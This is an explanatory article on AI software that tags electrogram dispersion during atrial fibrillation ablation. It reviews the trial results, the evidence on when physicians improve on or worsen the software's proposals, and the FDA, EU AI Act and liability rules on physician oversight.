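| Free of any atrial arrhythmia after one or two procedures | 76% | 71% |
| Repeat procedures | 47 | 34 |
| Patients with a major complication of the procedure | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patients with a minor complication of the procedure | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Mean procedure time | 178 minutes | 92 minutes |
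| Mean ablation time | 42 minutes | 20 minutes |

The 18-point difference in freedom from AF is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.0001). There was no difference at all in freedom from any atrial arrhythmia after one procedure, and the five-point difference after one or two procedures was not statistically significant.

### Why the two main results differ

Only the second measure includes atrial tachycardia. In the software group, 158 of 180 patients had no recurrence of AF, but only about 108 were free of any arrhythmia, so roughly 50 had atrial tachycardia without AF. The same subtraction gives about 18 patients for PVI alone.

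One explanation is that the extra scars caused the tachycardias. A wave can circle a patch of scar, or pass slowly through a gap between two lesions and re-enter the tissue it came from. *Segmental analysis of left atrial substrate severity predictors* notes that incomplete lines of ablation can promote arrhythmia in this way. Another explanation is that these patients would have relapsed anyway, and the ablation changed a disorganised rhythm into a more regular one. Both probably occurred, but the trial cannot separate them because nobody knows what rhythm a given patient would have had after PVI alone.

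If ablation did turn AF into tachycardia, the change might still be worthwhile, because a regular tachycardia is easier to map than AF and a second procedure may cure it. The trial only weakly supports this. The software group had 13 more repeat procedures, and its higher rate of freedom from arrhythmia afterwards could have been due to chance. Quality of life improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. This comparison is fair because the patients did not know which procedure they had received.

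The gap also narrows when success requires staying off antiarrhythmic drugs, which the main measure allowed. Among the successes on that measure, 91 of 158 in the software group took none of the main antiarrhythmic drugs between the third month and the twelfth, against 82 of 124 in the other group. That is 51% against 46% of everyone analysed. The FDA summary attributes the heavier drug use in the software group at least partly to atrial tachycardia. Some of the patients on drugs might have stayed free of AF without them, so the 5-point gap may understate the effect on AF, though the 18-point gap may still overstate the benefit to patients.

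Specialists have summarised TAILORED-AF in different ways. Taranto, Karnik and Doshi (2026), in *A Year in Review*, contrast it with SUPPRESS-AF, a "negative trial" in which operators ablated low-voltage areas after PVI. In SUPPRESS-AF, 61% of patients were free of AF and atrial tachycardia without drugs, compared with 50% after PVI alone, a difference that was not significant. But TAILORED-AF found no difference after one procedure on a measure that includes atrial tachycardia, so whether each trial is called positive or negative depends heavily on which outcomes were counted. *Ganglionated plexi ablation impact on atrial fibrillation mechanisms and outcomes* takes a stricter view. It cites the TAILORED-AF result for any arrhythmia and concludes that no strategy has yet proved superior to PVI alone in persistent AF.

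Five patients in each group had a major complication, which is reassuring, but with so few events the trial could not rule out a modest increase. Minor complications did increase, mainly because of fluid overload and problems with the pericardium, the sac around the heart. The summary links this increase to the longer procedures. Operators may also be less attentive when a procedure lasts three hours instead of one and a half, although the trial did not measure this.

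### Women in the trial

The clearest sign that some patients gain more than others comes from the women in TAILORED-AF, who made up 21% of participants. *Women with persistent atrial fibrillation need more than pulmonary vein isolation* (Deisenhofer, Seitz and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the men. After PVI alone, 50% of women were free of AF, against 70% of men. Among women who also had software-guided ablation, 76% were free of AF and 56% were free of any atrial arrhythmia, against 50% and 38% of women who had PVI alone. Among men, freedom from any atrial arrhythmia was almost the same with either treatment (62% and 61%).

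A plausible reason for the difference is that the women were about six years older on average and had more low-voltage tissue in the left atrium, so more of their AF may have depended on tissue outside the veins. If so, a minority of patients benefited even though the results for the whole trial were equal.

These results are uncertain, though, because only about 35 women had PVI alone, so each of them accounts for nearly three percentage points. *Women and atrial fibrillation*, an earlier conference abstract by Deisenhofer, Albenque and colleagues on the same 77 women, gave a smaller advantage for any arrhythmia, 56% against 46%. The article's figures are also hard to reconcile with the FDA summary. If women made up 19% of the group that had PVI alone, as Taranto and colleagues report, the article's rates for the two sexes average out at about 66% free of AF, compared with 70% in the summary.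 Different statistical methods may explain this. More importantly, a significant result in women and none in men does not establish that the treatment works differently in the two sexes. Establishing that would take a direct test of the difference, and preferably a new trial that enrols enough women.

### Repeat ablation and long-term follow-up

RESTART addressed the harder problem of treating patients whose AF has returned although their pulmonary veins are still isolated. Repeating PVI would not help them, so the operator has to look for targets elsewhere, and no alternative strategy is clearly best. *Repeat ablation strategies in atrial fibrillation patients with durably isolated pulmonary veins* cites a retrospective study of 367 such patients from 39 centres that found no significant difference between the strategies operators had used.

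Hummel, Zei and colleagues (2026), in *Reablation of atrial fibrillation targeting electrogram dispersion in patients with isolated veins*, enrolled 213 patients and analysed 93. Most of the others were excluded because the operator found a reconnected vein (80 patients) or could not induce AF (14). Twelve months after operators ablated the dispersion that the software detected, 83% of the 93 had no AF and 70% had no atrial arrhythmia.

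These are good results for such patients, but RESTART had no control group. Volta Medical compared the 70% with success rates of 29–37% in earlier studies of similar patients, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Volta Medical’s RESTART trial provides “promising findings” on AI solutions* (2026). Such comparisons can mislead. In REDO-FIRM, the conventional group did far better than the trial's planners had expected from earlier experience. The RESTART patients may also have been easier to treat than those in the earlier studies, or their monitoring may have missed more recurrences. The company also cites a large improvement in quality of life, but quality of life improved significantly in both groups of TAILORED-AF, so improvement after a procedure is weak evidence that the software helped. AF stopped during ablation in 54% of the RESTART patients, which is also weak evidence because FIRM ablation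 in CONFIRM had often stopped or slowed AF during the procedure too.

AF-CAM did randomise patients with persistent AF who were having a second ablation, though it used different software and most of its patients had a reconnected vein. The investigators' own algorithms scored each area for continuous fractionated activity and for dispersion, and in one group, operators ablated the areas in the top 10% for either score. *Repeat ablation for persistent AF* (Willems, Kuklik and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59.1% of this group were free of arrhythmia at one year, against 62.7% of those who had only another PVI. The median procedure took 161 minutes in the software-guided group and 87 in the other. The trial recruited just over a quarter of its planned 200 patients, so it could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm.

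There is little experience outside company-sponsored trials. *Ablation guidance by artificial intelligence in a real-world cohort* (Heil, Dagres and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 27 patients at one centre who had PVI and ablation of dispersion. AF or another arrhythmia returned in 33% of the 9 patients with paroxysmal AF and 60% of the 18 with persistent AF. With so few patients and no comparison group, these rates give only a rough idea of results in ordinary practice.

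A further registered study, TAILORED-LT (NCT06825104), is a follow-up of TAILORED-AF. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes a plan to follow 278 of the original patients for five years at 13 sites in France and Germany, finishing in December 2027. The main measure is again freedom from AF after one procedure, with or without drugs. The secondary measures may be more informative, because they include atrial tachycardia and the average number of further ablations, hospital stays and cardioversions (resets of the heart rhythm) per patient. They could show whether the early tachycardias passed or led to repeated treatment. However, patients have to consent again, and if those who return differ between the groups, the comparison will lose some of the protection that randomisation gave it.

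### What a comparison of whole strategies leaves open

Patients in the software group of TAILORED-AF had a longer procedure and about twice as much ablation as the control group, including lesions in places where control patients had none. The extra scar, wherever operators put it, might account for part of the difference in AF. The fixed set of extra lesions in PROMPT-AF also reduced recurrence. Isolating the effect of the software's choice of sites would require a control group that received a similar amount of extra ablation at sites chosen another way, for instance by operators reading the electrograms unaided. None of the trials described here included such a group.

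A comparison of strategies also doesn't show whether each individual proposal was correct. Suppose the software marks 20 regions in one patient, and ablating three of them is enough to prevent further AF. The patient counts as one success whether the operator ablates all 20 or only those three. The 17 unnecessary lesions would affect the result only if they caused a problem, such as an atrial tachycardia. The 88% figure therefore does not measure how often the software's proposals are correct.

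The trial's result also does not show how well the operators supervised the software. They may have weighed each proposal carefully or ablated every region it marked. The FDA summary does not include the number of proposals the software made or the number operators rejected, and no published paper on the trial appears to report them. Outside researchers cannot easily work out these numbers because, according to the trial's registration, there is no plan to share data on individual patients. Even with those data, linking an operator's habits to results would be difficult, because each of the 51 operators had fewer than four software cases if they shared them equally.

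Teams seem to vary in how much tissue they mark. *Women and atrial fibrillation* reports that dispersion covered about 14% of the left atrial surface in both sexes in TAILORED-AF, while Heil and colleagues marked 1.3%. The two groups may have measured area differently, for example if one counted only the tags and the other counted the region around them. The patients also differed, as a third of the smaller cohort had paroxysmal AF. Still, with a tenfold difference, two hospitals using software from the same family might be giving quite different treatments.

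The missing information matters more because one stated purpose of the software is to standardise ablation and make it depend less on who performs it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes this as the aim of an earlier study of VX1, with 85 patients and 17 operators. Every override brings some of that dependence back. An operator who rejects a proposal might spare the patient a needless scar and a later tachycardia, or might leave the source of the AF untouched. To learn which happens more often, investigators would have to randomise operators either to ablate every safe proposal or to use their own judgement, and then compare the patients' results.

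## Why the decision is left to the physician

Without a trial of that kind, the case for leaving the decision to the physician rests on argument and on experiments from other fields. The argument has four premises. The software labels a signal, but someone has to decide whether to destroy tissue in a particular patient's heart. The physician knows things about that patient that the software doesn't receive. Lesions are permanent, and each added one carries some risk. Finally, someone has to be accountable to the patient for the decision.

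All four are largely true. It is less clear that they add up to a physician who improves on the software's proposals.

### A label is only part of the decision

Whether to ablate depends, at least implicitly, on three quantities that a label of dispersion doesn't provide: the chance *p* that the patch helps to sustain this patient's AF, the benefit *B* of destroying it if it does, and the expected harm *H* of the lesion whether or not the patch matters. Ablation makes sense when *p* × *B* is greater than *H*. A correct label may raise *p* by some unknown amount, but it doesn't affect *B* or *H*.

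Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for medicine in general in *Beyond Automation*. They separate the questions of what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is and what a finding means in the circumstances, and they hold that a good answer to one doesn't settle the others. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) give a surgical example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. A model may put a patient's risk of dying during or soon after an operation at 20%, but a surgeon can't decide whether to operate from that figure alone, because it leaves out what would happen without surgery and what the patient wants.

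One objection is that a rule can close the gap. A hospital could tell operators to ablate every marked region unless doing so is unsafe, and TAILORED-AF tested a similar strategy. The operator also has no better way of estimating *p*. The premise therefore shows that there is a further decision to make, and that the physician's contribution to it probably lies in judging *B* and *H*.

The distinction between advice and decision can also disappear in practice. Leivaditis and colleagues point out that formally optional advice has the effect of a decision if clinicians routinely defer to it. If an operator ablates every site the software tags, the tags determine the treatment, even if the instructions for use leave that decision to the physician.

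### What the operator knows

Besides the anatomy around a patch, the classifier lacks information about the patient's history, health and preferences. The operator may know from an earlier procedure that a new lesion would leave a narrow channel of living muscle next to an old scar, where a tachycardia could start. A patient with a weak heart may not tolerate the fluid that comes with a longer procedure. Patients also differ in what they would risk to avoid a second procedure. They are sedated or under anaesthetic when the proposals appear, so the operator has to rely on what they said beforehand.

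A future version of the software could take in much of this data, as heart models already start from a scan. The patient's wishes are harder to supply, because someone has to ask about them and then work out how they apply to a finding that nobody discussed.

A more serious objection is that people often use extra information badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews evidence on officials who may overrule an algorithm. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. People also gave more weight to whatever the algorithm measured, usually without noticing. Similarly, an operator who sees a map covered in red tags might think more about dispersion and less about what lies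 behind the heart wall.

Operators may do better than judges, at least on anatomy. They can measure the distance between a patch and the oesophagus, and they understand what happens if heat crosses it, whereas a judge's impression of a defendant is weak evidence about how that person will behave. That advantage doesn't extend to an operator's vague feeling that a region looks unimportant.

### Overrides and the variation between operators

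If the software removes differences between operators, as intended, physicians who override it may bring those differences back. *Artificial intelligence software standardizes electrogram-based ablation outcome for persistent atrial fibrillation* (Seitz et al., 2022) tested whether it removes them by comparing one expert centre with seven satellite centres, all using VX1. AF stopped during the procedure in 92% of patients at the expert centre and 83% at the others, and neither this difference nor the difference in long-term results was statistically significant. In an editorial on the study, *Electrogram-based AF ablation*, Deisenhofer (2022) took this as an answer to the main criticism of the method, that less expert centres could not reproduce its results.

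The study supports that conclusion only weakly. With 85 patients, a nine-point gap between centres could be chance or a real difference. The investigators did not randomise patients. They also found no significant difference between their patients and a control group in which trained operators had identified dispersion by eye. This suggests that the software may bring other centres up to the level of those operators, but doesn't show that it surpasses them. The investigators compared results, so two centres could have had similar success rates while ablating different tissue.

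Uniform decisions are also valuable only when they are good ones. If two operators look at the same clean traces and only one calls them dispersed, the difference is noise, and software that removes it helps patients. If both accept the label but one declines to ablate because this patient's oesophagus is too close to the target, removing that difference would be a mistake. Whether an override reintroduces unwanted variation therefore depends on the operator's reason for it.

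### Whether a weaker reader can check a stronger one

The objection is strongest where the operator wants to overrule the label itself, because VX1 outperformed electrophysiologists in Volta Medical's own test. Green describes the general problem that an organisation adopts a system because it outperforms people at a task, then asks the same people to watch for its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should be involved at all if they could do better by always following the advice.

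The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but beat both where the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

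One of the experiments they discuss shows the pattern across two tasks, with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people advised by the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain why people who are less accurate than the AI supervise it poorly.

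If the ablation classifier reads dispersion better than most operators do, letting operators overrule it on dispersion should, on average, make the labels worse. Operators should do better on questions they can answer and the classifier can't, such as whether a lesion in a particular place would be dangerous.

Newer work hasn't overturned the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI. From 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage. The 2024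 analysis is also a closer match for ablation software, because the update excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers.

Other researchers think these averages are too pessimistic. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the loss in the 2024 analysis disappeared when it covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and argues that the poor result comes from experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. That may be true of tasks where people find out whether they were right, but an operator seldom does, because the return of AF months later doesn't show which decision was wrong.

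In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 medical studies, of which 121 reported a positive result for clinicians working with AI. Most of these compared them with clinicians working without AI, which is an easier test than comparing them with the AI alone as well. Only 26 studies concerned treatment decisions, and only four of those used patients' outcomes as a measure of success. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams seldom outperformed both the clinician and the AI.

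A less accurate reader can still help, but according to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, the person has to be surest when most likely to be right. The person's mistakes also need to differ from the machine's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the success of mixed groups to this difference, although the study behind it used written cases and no real patients. On a clean recording of dispersion, it is doubtful that the physician and the software make different mistakes, because the classifier learned from electrophysiologists. Their mistakes are more likely to differ when an electrode has lost contact, since the operator can look at the catheter's position and feel how it is sitting.

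These findings favour dividing the work over having a person review everything, but the direct evidence for that is thin. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts, but it describes that analysis as exploratory because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

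### Permanent lesions

An operator can't undo a lesion, and the extra scar in TAILORED-AF came with more atrial tachycardia. It seems reasonable to require more certainty before an irreversible act than before a reversible one.

But leaving a lesion out also carries risk. If the patch did sustain AF, the patient may need another procedure, and some of the danger comes from having a procedure at all. Taranto and colleagues describe a study of a new PVI catheter in which 4 of 146 patients had a serious adverse event. Two had injuries where the catheter entered the blood vessel, one had pneumonia, and one had cardiac tamponade, in which fluid around the heart stops it from filling. At least the first three events had nothing to do with the choice of any particular lesion, and a patient who returns for a second procedure faces those risks again. Because a needless lesion is permanent and an omitted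 one can still be added later, there is reason to be cautious, but the risks of a second procedure mean that permanence does not always decide the matter.

The permanence of ablation calls for caution, but a program could provide that by applying a stricter threshold near dangerous structures. The better argument for having a person decide comes from Leivaditis and colleagues, who hold that as AI moves from displaying anatomy to recommending or carrying out actions, safety depends on whether someone can recognise a failure and interrupt it before the error becomes irreversible. In ablation, the last chance to do so comes just before the energy is applied. After that, the operator can only stop adding to the damage and treat the complications.

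### Answering to the patient

According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, AI's weaknesses include having no values of its own and being unable to bear responsibility. A patient who wakes up with a complication needs someone to explain what happened and why, and to look after them. Leivaditis and colleagues therefore say that the clinician must still judge whether an output applies to this patient, spot unsafe advice, and explain the decision to accept or reject it. Manufacturers are responsible for design, validation and updates, and hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring. Patients keep the right to decide what matters to them.

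In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, 66% of the American public and 57% of physicians held the physician responsible for an error made with AI's help. Physicians were more likely than the public to blame the vendor (44% against 33%). The survey measured people's expectations, and people can expect a physician to answer for things the physician couldn't control.

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred it from a different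 tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were relying on misleading instruments in a plant whose managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

Green extends the criticism to policy. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rested on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing. He argues that such policies are themselves harmful, because they make a flawed system seem safe to adopt and shift the blame from those who chose it to those who use it. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, described it as a second opinion that staff would review. The ablation software could be defended in a similar way, since its maker can cite a test in which it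 outperformed electrophysiologists, and a hospital can point to the electrophysiologist as the safeguard.

Operators in an ablation laboratory have more control than the staff at Three Mile Island had. They can look at the raw traces and refuse any lesion, and no energy reaches the tissue unless they deliver it. They have much less control over the label, because they can't inspect the classifier and have only seconds to read the signal. It would be fair to hold an operator to account for ablating next to the oesophagus without checking, but not for failing to notice that an update had made the classifier worse on a certain type of catheter, which only the manufacturer or the hospital could have detected.

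Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and experiments with lay people, so it doesn't establish that electrophysiologists would oversee software badly. He also cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The question is mostly untested in medicine, where Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely measure it. Green's remedy still seems sound for a hospital. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review.

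### A correct label and a mistaken override

The inequality from earlier helps to separate good overrides from bad ones. The numbers here are invented. Measure benefit and harm in repeat procedures, so that sparing the patient one counts as 1, and suppose that a dispersed patch has a 15% chance of sustaining the AF. Then *p* × *B* is 0.15. Suppose also that a lesion has a 5% chance of causing a tachycardia that needs another procedure, so *H* is 0.05. On those figures the operator should ablate. (The sum treats each patch separately, although in reality lesions affect one another.)

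Now suppose the patch is on the thin back wall of the left atrium, directly in front of the oesophagus, and the operator is using radiofrequency heat. The traces are clean, the activations fill the cycle and the pattern holds steady, so the label is correct. But there is a 0.2% chance of injuring the oesophagus, which this patient regards as 100 times worse than a repeat procedure. That raises the harm by 0.20 to 0.25, and ablating would be wrong. If another patient regarded the injury as only 40 times worse, the harm would be 0.13 and ablation would just be justified. Nothing in the electrograms distinguishes these two patients. The operator might also have other options, for instance a form of energy less likely to injure the oesophagus.

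In the second case the patch is on the front wall, far from anything delicate, and the software colours it red. The operator glances at the traces and takes the AF cycle to be about 210 milliseconds. Activations spread over 155 milliseconds would cover only 74% of that, so the operator rejects the proposal. But the cycle is actually 170 milliseconds, and the activations cover 91% of it. The software's reading was good, and the operator has no other reason to hold back. With *p* × *B* still at 0.15 and *H* at 0.05, the override leaves the patient worse off by a tenth of a repeat procedure on average. It would be a poor decision even if the patch later proved irrelevant, because the operator had no grounds for thinking so.

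If the true figure is nearer 3% than 15%, as an operator might argue, then *p* × *B* falls below *H* and nobody should ablate the front-wall patch either. This view is reasonable, given the uncertainty in the guidelines about targets beyond PVI. But it is a doubt about the whole strategy, so the operator and the patient should act on it before the procedure, when they decide whether to use the software at all. Rejecting individual tags during the procedure doesn't address it.

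### Which parts belong to the physician

Under these arguments, the physician and patient decide together whether to look for targets beyond the pulmonary veins. The physician also judges whether a recording is good enough to interpret, because a person can notice poor contact and the software may have no way to report it. Once a site has a sound label, the physician decides whether to ablate there, how large to make the lesion and when to stop, taking into account the anatomy, existing scars and the patient's wishes. On these points the physician has information that the classifier lacks, and can give reasons that a colleague could check.

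The case for letting a quick look at a clean recording overrule the label is much weaker. An operator who doubts a label does better to hold the catheter still, measure the cycle again and see whether the software marks the patch a second time. If it does, and neither the anatomy nor the patient's condition gives a reason to hold back, following the proposal is usually the sounder choice once the team has adopted the strategy. Leivaditis and colleagues go further and say that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a strongly validated system without a defensible reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it blindly. In AF that applies only to the label, because only the label was tested against experts.

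## What regulators and courts expect of the physician

The FDA (2025) cleared Volta Medical's AF-Xplorer II as software that "assists operators" in annotating maps of the atria, by hand or automatically, for spatiotemporal dispersion. The agency's description does not mention ablation. The physician has to decide what to do about an annotated region, and American rules give little guidance on how. European rules on human oversight are more specific but do not yet apply to medical devices, and courts have decided very few cases.

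### What the FDA's clearance covers

For nearly five years the label also carried a disclaimer that the clinical significance of using the software to help find dispersed areas for ablation "has not been established by clinical investigations". The disclaimer was already there when VX1 went on sale in 2020, according to Innolitics' copy of the record. The FDA (2023) cleared the first AF-Xplorer in September 2023 with the same disclaimer.

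On 9 May 2025 the FDA cleared AF-Xplorer again, this time without it. The software had not changed, and Volta Medical had done no bench or animal tests for the application. The company based its request on the TAILORED-AF trial, which it described as new evidence on safety, effectiveness and performance.

The removal of the disclaimer does not mean the FDA found that ablating dispersion helps patients. The FDA clears products like this one by judging them "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale, which requires the intended use to stay the same, so Volta Medical told the agency that the software was still a tool for electrophysiological evaluation. The disclaimer had also been the only part of the indications that mentioned ablation, so the current indications describe what the software detects but not the evidence for acting on it. The public summary includes that evidence,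 including the equal results for any atrial arrhythmia, but the physician has to look it up.

Volta Medical's application for AF-Xplorer II suggests how the company expects operators to behave. The company had to show that merging the two colours for likelihood of dispersion made no practical difference, and it argued that operators had marked dispersion at a site whichever colour appeared. It gives no data for this, and the claim concerns annotating the map, not ablating. But if it is right, operators exercise little judgement until after the tag is on the map. The old colours could also have helped them decide which tags to doubt first, and the stability gauge only partly replaces that ranking.

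STAR Apollo, a rival product from the British company Rhythm AI, still carries the disclaimer in the version that the FDA (2025) cleared in December. The software detects places that repeatedly activate before their neighbours, marks them with red spheres, using larger spheres where this happens more often, and picks out the three most relevant. Rhythm AI says that the physician must make a further clinical assessment before any treatment decision, and that the product is not intended to direct treatment. Yet its stated aim is to help clinicians find places where AF may originate, and an operator who looks for these places during an ablation presumably intends to act on what the software shows.

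### Why the software counts as a medical device

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria a program must meet to qualify. The program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as a laboratory result or a guideline. It must support a health professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

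Ablation software fails the test on signals. The FDA's definition of a signal includes what a system of sensors measures in or on the body for a medical purpose. The agency treats repeated measurements as a pattern, and software that analyzes patterns fails the test too. An electrogram sampled 1,000 times a second is plainly covered. The guidance does not discuss ablation, but its examples leave little doubt that ablation software is a device. They include even a program that examines five successive intervals between heartbeats, finds a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up.

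This test depends on the program's inputs, so whether the program uses machine learning doesn't matter. STAR Apollo uses fixed equations, and the FDA regulates it in the same class as AF-Xplorer II.

Physician review does not exempt the software either. The FDA's examples of devices include software that draws up a radiotherapy plan for a professional to review. They also include software that builds a three-dimensional model of the airways from a scan to help physicians place catheters and markers, which the FDA regards as giving a specific treatment directive. By analogy, a map of tags used to position an ablation catheter arguably directs treatment too, even if the word "assists" suggests otherwise. The software is not exempt in any case, because it has already failed the test on signals.

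The FDA reviews software regulated as a device before it goes on sale, but this does not guarantee that anyone has tested whether physicians catch the software's errors. The guidance only distinguishes software that is a device from software that is not, and does not cover the other legal requirements for devices. The public summaries for AF-Xplorer, AF-Xplorer II and STAR Apollo describe no test of whether operators notice a wrong proposal.

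### Independent review and time pressure

Of the requirements in American law, independent review comes closest to testing whether a clinician can really oversee a program. The FDA recommends that makers meet this requirement by stating in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs and of what quality, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data.

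In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's records and latest mammography report and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the clinician has plenty of time to consider the list. The program still fails the agency's requirement because the clinician can't tell which information it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

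Volta Medical's software does well against the same standard in one respect and poorly in others. The operator can see the traces behind each colour, which is more than the mammography program offers. But the 2020 summary leaves gaps about how the company tested the classifier, and the software has no separate output for an unreadable signal. The instructions supplied to hospitals may contain more than the public summaries. The software does not have to meet this standard, because failing it would only confirm that the software is a device.

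The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot pass the test of independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. According to the guidance, automation bias, which includes errors of both commission and omission, increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information.

This part of the guidance changed twice in January 2026. The 2022 version considered time pressure when testing whether software supports or directs a clinician's judgement. On 6 January the FDA moved it to the test of independent review, and on 29 January it issued the current version, which deletes leftover references to time-critical decisions elsewhere in the text. Lawyers see little practical difference, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*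 (2026) notes that the FDA's approach is unchanged and that "time-critical" is still undefined.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) is more critical. The law firm calls the FDA's position controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and it objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. The objection to the citation is fair, but the claim that urgency makes the bias worse could still be true, and experiments with clinicians can test it.

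Ablation for AF does not fit neatly into the FDA's category of time-critical decisions. The agency's examples involve conditions such as stroke, sepsis and heart attack, where delay does harm. Most AF ablations are planned in advance, and an operator who is unsure can keep the catheter still and look again. In practice, though, the operator reads the signal at each site in seconds, dozens of times, during a procedure that may last three hours. The agency's concern, that the physician has too little time to consider other information, may therefore apply even though the decision isn't urgent.

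### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs treatment decisions.

Article 14 places the first duty on the provider, usually the manufacturer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the user's organisation to carry out, or both. The article also lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do. The right-hand column below shows what each item could mean in an ablation laboratory.

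| Article 14 requires that overseers can | Possible meaning during ablation |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which catheters the software supports, and spot a colour that comes from a noisy electrode |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Know that a red signal can discourage them from reading the traces |
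| Interpret the output correctly | Understand that red means a likely pattern of dispersion, not a proven source of AF |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse a proposal, or delete a tag that the software placed automatically |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Turn off automatic tagging, or continue without the software |

Operators can already do the last two, since the software does not control the ablation catheter. The item on automation bias is the most distinctive but perhaps the weakest, because it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias, and someone can know about a bias and still show it. A manufacturer might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual and a slide in the training course. The opening duty, that people can oversee the system *effectively*, could be read more strictly, as requiring the manufacturer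 to have evidence that operators catch errors. But the article doesn't specify a detection rate or a test.

Article 26 gives the hospital its own duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where an engineer places the tags, the hospital would have to decide whether the engineer is one of those people, and whether the engineer may leave out a tag without asking the electrophysiologist. The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That might cover the choice of mapping catheter, though the Act doesn't discuss such cases.

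The hospital must also monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

Deployers also have to keep the system's automatically generated logs, if they control them, for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Ablation trials usually measure success at 12 months, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six would lose the record of the software's proposals before it knew how the patient had done. Rules on medical records may require it to keep some of this information longer. Article 26 does not require hospitals to record which proposals operators rejected, or why.

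None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. New classifiers like those Volta Medical introduced with AF-Xplorer II might count as such a change. Meanwhile, the EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, but they do not name automation bias.

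### Liability for following or rejecting advice

In malpractice cases, American courts judge physicians by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would have done in similar circumstances. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a society of American surgeons, find little precedent on AI. They conclude that the surgeon is still the final decision-maker, and is negligent in following AI advice that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts have held physicians liable for relying on mistaken guidelines or diagnostic software, and judges have stressed that physicians must verify critical information themselves.

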